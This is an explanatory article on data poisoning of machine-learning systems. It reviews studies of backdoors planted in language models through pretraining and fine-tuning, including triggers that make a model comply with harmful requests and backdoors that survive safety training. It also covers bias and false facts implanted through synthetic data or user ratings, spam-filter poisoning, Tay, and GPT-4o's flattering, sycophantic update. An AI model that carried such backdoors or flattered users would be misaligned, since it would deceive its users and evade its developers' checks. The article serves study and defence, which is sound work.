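Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, they train the model on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its parameters until it is good at predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is bad at following instructions. In fine-tuning, they turn it into an assistant by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with helpful answers and dangerous requests paired with refusals. Some fine-tuning also uses people's ratings of the model's answers.

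In pretraining, the label at each point is the next token in the text, so anyone whose web page or comment gets into the training set supplies both the inputs and the labels. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, but developers often buy it from contractors or generate it with other models, and an attacker could tamper with either source.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a share of the pretraining data. In a 2024 experiment, poisoning 0.1% of the text was enough to plant several kinds of backdoor. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If an attack's success depended on this share, larger models would be harder to poison because developers train them on more text.

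In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set, and trained every combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times.

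Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

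The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model at the standard amount of text and 0.00016% for the largest, which had more than 20 times as much clean text. The backdoor appeared at similar stages of training in all sizes, after the models had processed similar numbers of poisoned documents.

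Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor, which made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. They continued its pretraining from a halfway point, with poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many fell into the same batch, the group of examples used for each update to the parameters. The researchers suspect that a certain number of separate updates must include poison. A real attacker's documents would probably be scattered across many batches.

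The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available assistant, on poisoned examples in which the model complied with harmful requests containing a trigger. For each poisoned example, they added one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. Increasing the remaining clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger. GPT-3.5-turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, behaved the same way.

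Further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. The rate depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, but they compared only three mixtures, too few to find a rule. In another run, they used five fully poisoned batches near the end of a schedule of about 143,000 batches. The backdoor's success rate fell quickly at first during the clean training that followed, then more slowly. The model also stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident.

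Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors, and those they planted in pretraining did not survive later fine-tuning. Their result is often quoted as showing that 250 documents can compromise any language model, but they don't claim that 250 is a universal threshold, and more complicated behaviour might need more examples.

### Why the trigger matters

Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to teach the model a different response. The attacker may control only a tiny share of the training set but still supply almost all the documents that contain the trigger. The spammer who planted "refund" messages had to compete with 900 genuine spam messages, but a backdoor attacker avoids that competition by choosing a phrase that almost nobody else uses.

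An attacker who wants a model to give false or prejudiced answers usually can't rely on a trigger, because the people who ask about vaccines or immigration won't type it. The poison has to change answers to ordinary questions, and the training set may already contain thousands of legitimate documents on those topics. The 250-document result therefore doesn't show how much poison such an attack needs.

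One fine-tuning experiment suggests that the share of poisoned examples can matter more than their number when an attack aims for a broad change in behaviour. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, an online post about attacks that make a model fonder of a chosen subject, reports that 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, a 40% share in both cases. This result could also mean that 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough. A commenter on the post gave a plausible reason why it differs from Souly and colleagues' result, suggesting that clean data counteracts a general change in behaviour but not one tied to a rare phrase.

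### False medical claims

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested misinformation that needs no trigger. They used The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and used GPT-3.5 to write convincing false articles. They then replaced some of the training text with these articles and gradually reduced the amount to find how little would still have an effect.

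In the smallest attack, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. They used 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the researchers as finding a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The rest of the headline, "the Whole Thing Becomes Compromised", greatly exaggerates this result.

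The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, so a hospital that relied on those tests would not notice the attack. In the larger attacks, the models also gave more harmful answers about medical subjects that the false articles didn't cover. TechSpot reports that neither instruction fine-tuning nor prompt changes fixed the models.

The false articles made up only 0.001% of the training data, but most of The Pile has nothing to do with medicine. The 60 medical topics together appear in about 4.5% of its documents, or roughly 0.075% per topic. If vaccines are a typical topic, the false articles made up something like 1% of the text about them. That is about a thousand times the overall rate, though still a small share for an attack without a trigger.

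The researchers also estimated that poisoning Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. This assumes that the poisoned share of the training data must stay at 0.001%. If only the number of poisoned articles mattered, 2,000 would be enough for the larger model too. The estimate doesn't test which assumption is right, but even 40,000 articles would be cheap to write, and getting them into the training set would be harder than writing them.

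### Political and demographic bias

Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese state media is further evidence that text can bias a model without a trigger. Even training on ordinary Chinese web pages made Llama 2's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, though less so than training on news articles the government had scripted. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on unscripted news from state-controlled media, its answer described a hybrid system. After training on scripted news, its answer was no, with a reference to a "people's democracy".

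The researchers fine-tuned each version of the model on standard English instructions before testing it, and the bias survived, though fine-tuning in English may do little to change answers in Chinese. Waight and colleagues report that the bias spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

A careful reader could recognise state propaganda or a false article about vaccines, but Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that a model can also pick up a stereotype from text that never mentions the group. Their attack relies on subliminal learning, in which a model fine-tuned on another model's output acquires traits that the output doesn't visibly express. They first fine-tuned a "teacher" model on reckless advice about extreme sports, which weakened its safety training. They then had the teacher write stories and code while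 instructed to treat a stereotype as fact, for example that Muslims are dangerous. After deleting anything that referred to the group, even indirectly, they fine-tuned ordinary "student" models on the rest.

The researchers tested the students with questions that gave too little information for an answer, such as which of two people had probably planted a bomb. The correct answer was always "unknown". They scored each model as follows:

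bias score = β · (1 − accuracy) · 100

β measures how strongly the model's answers favour the stereotype. A model that names someone in 30% of the questions, and always picks the stereotyped group, scores 30. The table gives the average rise in this score across four stereotypes, about Muslims, poor people, Black people and men.

| Student model | After training on stories | After training on code |
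|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2 | 15.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.5 | 2.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 16.4 | 5.5 |

These are mostly the highest scores the student models reached at any point in training. They overstate what an attacker could expect, because the victim decides when to stop training. The bias was fairly specific. At one stage, Llama's score for Muslims had risen by 31.7, while its average for other religious groups had fallen by 3.0. When the student models generated free text instead of choosing between answers, the share of biased responses rose by 26 to 62 percentage points. Cho and colleagues report that scores on general tests of reasoning and coding hardly changed.

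Existing prejudice probably made the attack easier. When the researchers tried to implant opposite beliefs, such as that poor people are diligent, the share of responses expressing them rose by less than five points. Solutions to maths problems transmitted almost no bias, perhaps because they leave the teacher few choices about what to write. The attack worked much better when teacher and student came from the same model family. With data from a Llama teacher, Mistral's average score rose by 6.6 instead of 19.3, and OLMo became slightly less biased. An attacker would therefore benefit from knowing which model the victim plans to fine-tune.

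All the students' fine-tuning data came from the biased teacher, a poisoning rate of 100%. The experiment doesn't show how much clean data would cancel the effect, or whether more clean data would always help.

Poison could also affect tasks in which nobody asks about a group. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes an attack that makes models that summarise documents portray men as leaders more often, without changing the facts or the tone.

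### When clean data makes poison stronger

Adding clean data normally weakens poison, or makes little difference if the poison relies on a rare trigger. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poison had almost no effect until they added clean data.

In the main experiment, researchers told a model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on these examples, never answered ordinary questions in German, even when they mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never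 did otherwise.

The extra training did not cause the effect. Training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned examples without clean ones produced German at a rate of at most 4.0%. With the training set held at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned and was zero when the examples were all clean or all poisoned.

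Subliminal learning isn't necessary for this. In another experiment, 600 training examples answered Michael's requests for a bird with names that had gone out of use since the 19th century. Training Qwen3-8B on these examples alone made it sound like a person from that century in 8.1% of its answers to Michael on other subjects. Adding 20,000 examples that gave other users current bird names raised this to 71.9%.

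The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues took 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, added a white patch to one corner and labelled them "7". They fine-tuned the classifier on these and on unpatched, correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The patch made it classify new digits from 0 to 4 as "7" almost every time, but did so for only 9.8% of the other digits tested. Adding 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 raised that rate to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%. The clean digits from 0 to 4 had extended an existing backdoor to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

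### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. In the German experiment, it would predict how German an answer is, from 0 to 1:

German = u · task + v · trigger

"Task" is 1 if the prompt asks for a list of numbers, and "trigger" is 1 if it mentions Michael. The poisoned examples have 1 for both, and the regression treats them as fully German because a German-speaking teacher wrote them. Any weights that add up to 1 fit them perfectly, so the poisoned data can't show whether the task or the name is responsible. The penalty decides. For n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, training makes this sum as small as possible:

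n_p · (1 − u − v)² + (n_c + a) · u² + c · v²

The constants a and c set the penalties on the two weights. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task shapes the whole prompt and response while the trigger is only a name. Without clean data, it is therefore cheaper to attribute the German to the task. Each clean example contains the task without the German, which makes a large u more costly. The best value of v is

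v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so v is also the regression's prediction of how German the answer will be. The table uses Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples.

| Clean examples | Weight on the task, u | Weight on the name, v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
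| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

The last figure is close to the 72% in the experiment, but this is weak evidence because the researchers chose the constants for illustration. The regression is more convincing as evidence of the general pattern. Without clean data, increasing the poisoned examples from 5,000 to 100,000 leaves v at 0.03, which is consistent with the experiment, where adding more poison also failed.

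The full formula multiplies n_c by a number q between 0 and 1, which measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and v again stays at 0.03. In the experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions did bring the rate of German answers back to 0%.

The same arithmetic may explain why the number of poisoned examples matters in some attacks and their share of the data matters in others. When there are many clean examples, the last term in the formula is close to zero and v approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the number of clean examples from 100,000 to ten million raises v only from 0.76 to 0.77. Souly and colleagues trained their models on a vast amount of clean text without the trigger, so their results fit this case.

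Without a trigger, only the task weight can account for the trait, and the best value becomes

u = n_p / (n_p + n_c + a)

This is nearly the same as the poisoning rate. It is 0.40 both with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples and with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples, which is consistent with the result in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*. A regression with two weights shows that the two findings are compatible, but it can't prove how a language model behaves.

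The formula also leaves some results unexplained. Gemma-3-4b-it, another small language model, learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, which the formula rules out. When the researchers replaced the usual training algorithm with a simpler one, Gemma never learned the German backdoor. The effect also weakened again when there were so many clean examples that the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. Souly and colleagues' backdoors worked with far fewer than one per batch, so that limit can't apply to every attack.

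Political bias can also depend on a trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment in which Keshavs (2026) planted such a bias in Qwen3.5-9B by poisoning 0.5% to 20% of 20,000 fine-tuning examples. The effect didn't grow in proportion to the share poisoned. Because the training set stayed the same size, the number of poisoned examples rose with the share, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

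### Untested model sizes and training stages

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with up to 13 billion parameters. They found no sign that larger models resist poisoning better, but nobody has published a comparable test on a model near the size of today's leading systems. Clarke and colleagues worked with language models of about 4 and 8 billion parameters. Nearly all their fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They did not test pretraining or the full fine-tuning of larger models, so it isn't known whether clean web text can strengthen poison in the same way there.

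The largest model Cho and colleagues tested was Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. Its bias score for Muslims rose by about 23 points, even though the fine-tuning data came from a different family of models. The other stereotypes had less effect. The researchers tested only fine-tuning on example answers, not on ratings.

The biggest gap in the evidence is whether poison introduced in pretraining survives later training. In the 2024 experiment, backdoors that produced gibberish survived fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but most of those that produced harmful answers did not. Another 2024 study, by Hubinger and colleagues, found that backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models survived standard safety training, especially in the larger models, but the researchers had inserted them through fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Souly and colleagues consider the evidence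 on persistence inconclusive.

Most of this work also measures only what a chatbot writes. Developers now train many models further to act as agents that run programs or use other software, and a backdoor in an agent could trigger a harmful action instead of a bad answer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that earlier pretraining studies did not examine such actions, and extends this research to agents that have gone through the whole training process.

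## Skewing a deployed model through user reports and ratings

An attacker who can't get text into a developer's training set may still be able to change the model after release, because many companies train on their users' reactions. A mail provider's filter, for example, sorts incoming messages into inboxes and spam folders. When users press "report spam" or "not spam", the provider saves those messages with the users' verdicts as labels and retrains the filter on them at the next update. The retrained filter then sorts later messages, which affects how users respond to them.

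A spammer needs only ordinary accounts to submit false labels. Few users mark messages as "spam" or "not spam", so a small number of accounts can supply a large share of the labels. Suppose a spammer sends a message to 100,000 honest users and to 1,000 accounts that the spammer controls. If 1% of the honest users report it as spam, the provider gets 1,000 correct labels. If all of the spammer's accounts mark it "not spam", the provider also gets 1,000 false labels, so about 1% of the recipients have supplied half of the labels.

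The filter's own decisions can make this imbalance worse. Once it starts blocking the campaign, honest users rarely see the message and have no reason to report it, but the spammer's accounts can keep opening their spam folders and pressing "not spam". If the false labels get the campaign back into inboxes, honest users start reporting it again, which pushes the filter back toward blocking it. The spammer may therefore have to repeat the attack, and the combined effect of the repeated shifts depends on how the provider retrains the filter.

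### False "not spam" reports

Between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", according to Bursztein. Bursztein says some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly make such attempts, but doesn't say how many accounts the groups used or whether any attempt changed what the filter let through. The case is good evidence that spammers try this attack, but not that it succeeds. Gmail also combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so a spammer who skewed one part would still have to get past the others.

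Spammers had used the same method years earlier. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of voting data from a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using bots to cast false "not spam" votes from hijacked accounts. They call this a vote gaming attack. The false votes let a spammer's internet addresses keep sending mail for longer, so the attack can affect a sender's reputation as well as how the filter classifies a message. Hijacked accounts are probably more useful for this than new ones because their owners have built up a normal history of sending and reading mail.

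### Poisoning SpamBayes without pressing a button

A spammer can also poison a filter through mail that other people label correctly, as in the 2008 attack with word-stuffed spam. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested two versions of that attack on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrained the filter periodically, for example weekly, on all the mail its staff received. The attacker could write the body of an email but not its header, and the filter always trained on the attacker's messages as spam.

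SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

score = s / (s + h)

A spam filter can score a word as s/(s + h), where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 messages of each kind. A client's name appears in 20 legitimate messages and no spam, so its score is 0. If an attacker sends 100 spam messages containing the name, s rises to 100/5,100, or about 2%, while h stays at 0.4%, and the score rises to 0.83. The word "meeting" appears in 1,000 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages, so 100 more spam messages containing it would raise its score only from 0.09 to 0.16.

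SpamBayes partly protects against sparse evidence by pulling the score of a rarely seen word towards a default value. But attack messages containing the word make it less rare, which weakens this protection too. To classify an email, the filter combines the scores of up to 150 words in the email, choosing those with scores furthest from the middle of the range. It delivers the email if the combined score is at most 0.15, treats it as spam if the score is above 0.9, and marks it "unsure" in between.

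In a dictionary attack, the attacker doesn't know what mail the victim receives, so they put as many words as possible into each message. Nelson and colleagues compared an English dictionary of 98,568 words with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. Adding 101 attack messages to 10,000 ordinary ones, a poisoning rate of 1%, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack hardly changed how the filter classified spam. The researchers expected the spammer to benefit anyway, because a user who kept losing legitimate mail would turn the filter off or search the spam folder by hand.

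The 101 attack messages made up only 1% of the messages, but each contained tens of thousands of words, so together they had about three times as many words as the 10,000 original ones. An administrator who checked message sizes would have noticed them easily. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an attacker could adjust the messages to avoid such checks, but they didn't test how much damage shorter messages would do.

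A focused attack needs much less text because it targets one expected email. For example, a contractor might want a customer to miss a rival's bid, and send the customer spam that names the rival's products and staff. The researchers tested this on 20 randomly chosen emails and a mailbox of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack messages that contained only 30% of the target email's words, the filter no longer classified 60% of the targets as legitimate. With 100 attack messages that contained half of the words, 32% of the targets failed to get through. Partial guesses work because the guessed words' scores rise a lot, while the other words' scores fall only slightly.

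SpamBayes learned from messages alone and did not combine reports from many users. A modern provider also has more information about senders. The experiment is still relevant to providers that check users' reports carefully, because it involves no false reports. Nelson and colleagues also point out that an attacker who could get messages labelled legitimate could do more, including placing spam directly in the inbox.

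### Using feedback against other people

In feedback weaponization, an attacker harms a target by submitting false reports or ratings. The contractor's attack also harms a competitor, but it uses mail that really is spam. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores to lower its ranking. Bursztein also found a black-market advertisement for using Google to take out a competitor, and lists revenge and covering one's tracks as other motives.

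Attackers usually label bad content as good to skew a model, and good content as bad to weaponize feedback. But they can also harm people with false approval. Bursztein describes many cases in which attackers added fake approval to legitimate content, either to hide which content was their own or to get Google to penalise innocent people for approval they hadn't bought. If a company punishes whoever benefits from fake likes, attackers can easily harm anyone they choose by adding fake likes to that person's content.

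Feedback weaponization is data poisoning only if a model trains on the feedback. Suppose a store ranks apps by average rating, and an app has 10,000 ratings that average 4.5. Adding 5,000 one-star ratings lowers the average to 3.3, and the store can restore it by deleting them. But if a model trains on the ratings, it may learn to penalise other apps that resemble the target, and deleting the false ratings won't correct the model until the store retrains it.

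The victims also differ in how likely they are to notice. A developer whose app suddenly drops in the rankings has a strong reason to complain. When a spammer skews a filter, many users each get a little more spam, and most will probably just delete it.

### What happened to Tay

People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of users poisoning a deployed model. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later, after it posted racist and sexist messages. Microsoft said in a statement reported in *Fortune* that "[a]s it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Ingram, 2016).

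In its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the US research organisation MITRE lists Tay as a case of data poisoning. According to the entry, Tay used its conversations as training data, and a coordinated group skewed that data with offensive language. Tay then repeated this language to users who hadn't prompted it. MITRE also says the attackers used a "repeat after me" function, which made Tay repeat whatever a user had just written.

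That function could account for most of the offensive messages without any learning. *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, reviews tens of thousands of Tay's messages and concludes that the objectionable ones were almost always text that users had asked Tay to repeat. Users then shared screenshots that left out the request. The post also cites a researcher who believed the function came from old hand-written chatbot rules that Microsoft had forgotten to remove. Journalists at *The Verge* searched more than 96,000 of Tay's messages and likewise found that many of the worst were copies.

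Dictation doesn't explain all of Tay's offensive replies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". It also denied the Holocaust in answer to a direct question. These replies don't prove that Tay had learned from its attackers. Microsoft had built it partly from public data, which could easily have contained such material, and a chatbot can also pick up a theme from earlier in the same conversation without any change to its parameters.

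Microsoft would have to publish records of Tay's updates to show that users had poisoned it, or examples of phrases that appeared in its replies to other people only after attackers had used them. Without such evidence, Tay is a better example of an unsafe feature than of data poisoning. Users could in principle poison a chatbot this way if its developer fine-tunes it on their conversations. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) dates the first study of deliberately making deployed chatbots toxic to 2023, seven years after Tay.

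### How a rating changes a language model

Modern chatbots usually don't update themselves during a conversation. Developers collect ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and use them later in preference tuning, which makes answers that people like more probable and answers they dislike less so. One method, KTO, works directly on individual ratings. It compares the model being trained with a fixed copy of the original:

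r = log(new probability of the answer ÷ original probability)

If training doubles the probability of an answer, r rises from 0 to 0.69. For each rated answer, KTO then calculates the loss

ℓ = 1 − σ(f · β · (r − z₀))

where f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method reacts to changes in r. The baseline z₀ measures how far the model's answers have moved from the original's overall. After a thumbs-up, the loss falls as r rises, so training adjusts the parameters to make every word of that answer more likely. After a thumbs-down, it does the reverse. Another method, DPO, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and widens the gap in r between the preferred answer and the rejected one.

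The model uses the same parameters for every prompt and every user, so a rating on one answer also affects answers to similar questions from other people. Attackers can exploit this by writing prompts and choosing ratings, but the model writes the answers, so they have less control than attackers who poison web pages.

Many developers also train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will like, then have the language model write new answers and reinforce the ones that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model for Meta's AI assistant that learned from a million conversations, 10% of which had received a "love" reaction. It gave high scores to warm, emotional language and often to farewells, perhaps because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. It was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the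 researchers considered it useful only for improving tone and style.

### Teaching a model false facts through ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker with an ordinary account could use ratings to change what a model treats as fact. Their main model was Zephyr-7B-beta, an openly available chatbot with seven billion parameters. They tuned it with KTO on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. The poisoned data promoted claims about invented animals, false financial news, or computer code that skipped a standard security check.

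The first experiment tested preference tuning with an attacker who had direct access to the training data and could write the answers as well as the ratings. The tuned model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of answers to open-ended ones. Its score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%. Preference tuning can therefore teach a model new facts as well as a new style, but ordinary users don't have this kind of access.

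To test an attacker who can only submit prompts and rate answers, the researchers looked for requests that the model would sometimes answer with the false statement and sometimes with the true one. The attacker approves the false answers and disapproves the true ones. If the model never gave the false answer, there would be nothing to approve, and if it always did, training could hardly make that answer more likely. In separate tests, such requests produced the false statement 68% of the time with Zephyr, 47% with a Qwen model of similar size and 43% with OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers didn't train GPT-5 on the results, so the 43% shows only that the first step, getting both false and true answers, works on a stronger model.

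These are the results with ratings alone, again with 2,000 training examples and 10% of them poisoned:

| What the attacker promoted | Chosen in multiple-choice questions | Given in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 51% or 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false claims about animals 5% of the time. The higher figure, 65%, comes from requests that also included the question the attacker wanted to influence. These changes are large, but each question had only two options, so a model that picked at random would score 50%. A model that scores 51% no longer favors the true claim, but it does not consistently choose the false one either. For financial news, the model already chose the false claim 34% of the time before the attack.

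The attack mostly failed in the open-ended tests, which are closer to how people use chatbots. On animals and news, the model went back to its original answers in every test with up to 5,000 training examples and up to 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that insecure code was easier because the model already knew how to write it, so the ratings only had to make it prefer one familiar option over another.

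The effect was also much weaker with DPO, at a reported 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. The paper describes this as comparable to the effect with KTO, which is hard to reconcile with KTO's 51% and 65%. The experiment is good evidence that ratings can shift a model between behaviours it already has, but weak evidence that they can make it generate a new falsehood on its own.

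### Whether an attacker could supply 10% of the ratings

Hillel and colleagues consider a 10% share realistic because honest feedback still outnumbers the attacker's by nine to one. That share might be realistic at a small company with few users, but it is harder to reach at a large service. To control 10% of the million conversations that trained Meta's reward model, an attacker would need 100,000 poisoned examples, 500 times as many as in the main experiment. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* notes that poisoning human feedback may take an impractical amount of data.

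But the attacker may need less than 10%. When about 1% of the examples were poisoned (100 alongside 10,000 clean ones), the model still chose false financial news 73% of the time in multiple-choice questions. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. An attacker could easily produce 100 ratings with a few accounts.

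That conclusion probably doesn't hold for every subject. The clean feedback in the experiment covered general topics, so little of it counteracted the poisoned feedback. In a real service, thousands of honest users might ask how the market is doing and rate the accurate answers highly. An attacker would face less honest feedback in a data void, a subject few people ask about, but few people would see the false answer.

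A company can also reduce an attacker's influence by training on only some of the ratings it receives. It might use a small random sample, limit how many come from one account, or discard repetitive prompts. If it trains a reward model first, the false ratings have to change that model's scores before they can affect the chatbot. Hillel and colleagues trained directly on the rated answers and didn't test using a reward model. A reward model like Meta's, which barely distinguishes true answers from false ones, might not pass on a specific false fact at all.

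### When honest ratings skew a model

In April 2025, ratings helped skew ChatGPT without any known attacker. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company had noticed a problem by 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

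OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Giving user ratings more weight can make a model favor flattery. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. This can happen without any false ratings. If users enjoy flattery even slightly more than is good for them, training will reinforce that preference in millions of later conversations.

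Ratings were probably not the only cause. The update also included changes to the model's memory and newer training data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have contributed to the problem. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account includes an experiment that removed only the new ratings signal, so the size of its effect isn't known.

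The episode was not data poisoning as defined here, because the users were giving their honest opinions. But their ratings changed the model through the same loop that an attacker would use, and OpenAI's checks before release failed in a way that could also help an attacker. The company had let a small number of users try the new version and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used it. These users liked it, but a test based on what users like is unlikely to catch a model that has learned to please them too much. Although some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, the company gave more weight to the users' positive results and released it.

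## Gradual poisoning of models that keep learning

A spammer who repeats an attack after every retraining gains most if each round builds on the last. Each shift that is small enough for the model's owner to accept becomes the baseline for the next one. How far the spammer can shift the model this way depends mainly on how quickly old data loses its influence on the model and how much legitimate data arrives along with the spammer's.

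*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) analyzes gradual poisoning of a simple anomaly detector, a program that flags unusual events. In the paper's example, the detector protects a web server. It converts each request into a list of numbers, takes the mean of n past requests, and raises an alarm if a new request is further than a fixed distance r from that mean. Normal traffic changes over time, so the detector updates the mean with every request it accepts, but not with those it flags.

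### How small shifts add up

Suppose an attacker wants to send a malicious request that lies 3r from the mean. The detector would flag it, so the attacker first has to move the mean by 2r. The detector ignores requests beyond r when it updates, so the most effective choice is a harmless request exactly r from the mean, in the direction of the malicious one. This moves the mean slightly in that direction, so the next request can lie slightly further out.

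If the detector keeps its whole history, the first planted request is one of n + 1 and moves the mean by r/(n + 1). The second moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i planted requests, the total shift is

r/(n + 1) + r/(n + 2) + … + r/(n + i) ≈ r · ln(1 + i/n)

Each request has less effect than the one before, because the history keeps growing. Suppose instead that the detector has a limited memory and always gives the newest request a weight of 1/n, reducing the weight of all older requests. Each planted request then moves the mean by r/n, so i requests move it by r · i/n. The table shows how many requests the attacker needs if n is 1,000.

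| Shift of the mean | Whole history kept | Newest request always weighted 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2r | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3r | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5r | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The number of requests an attacker needs grows exponentially with the shift if the detector never forgets, but only in proportion to the shift if its memory is limited. Nelson and Joseph published the exponential result in 2006, but Kloft and Laskov consider it of little practical use because a detector that never forgets also adjusts very slowly to legitimate changes, and it is updated so that it can adjust. Limited memory with a larger n is a compromise. At n = 10,000, the attacker needs ten times as many requests, but the detector also takes ten times as long to follow a real change.

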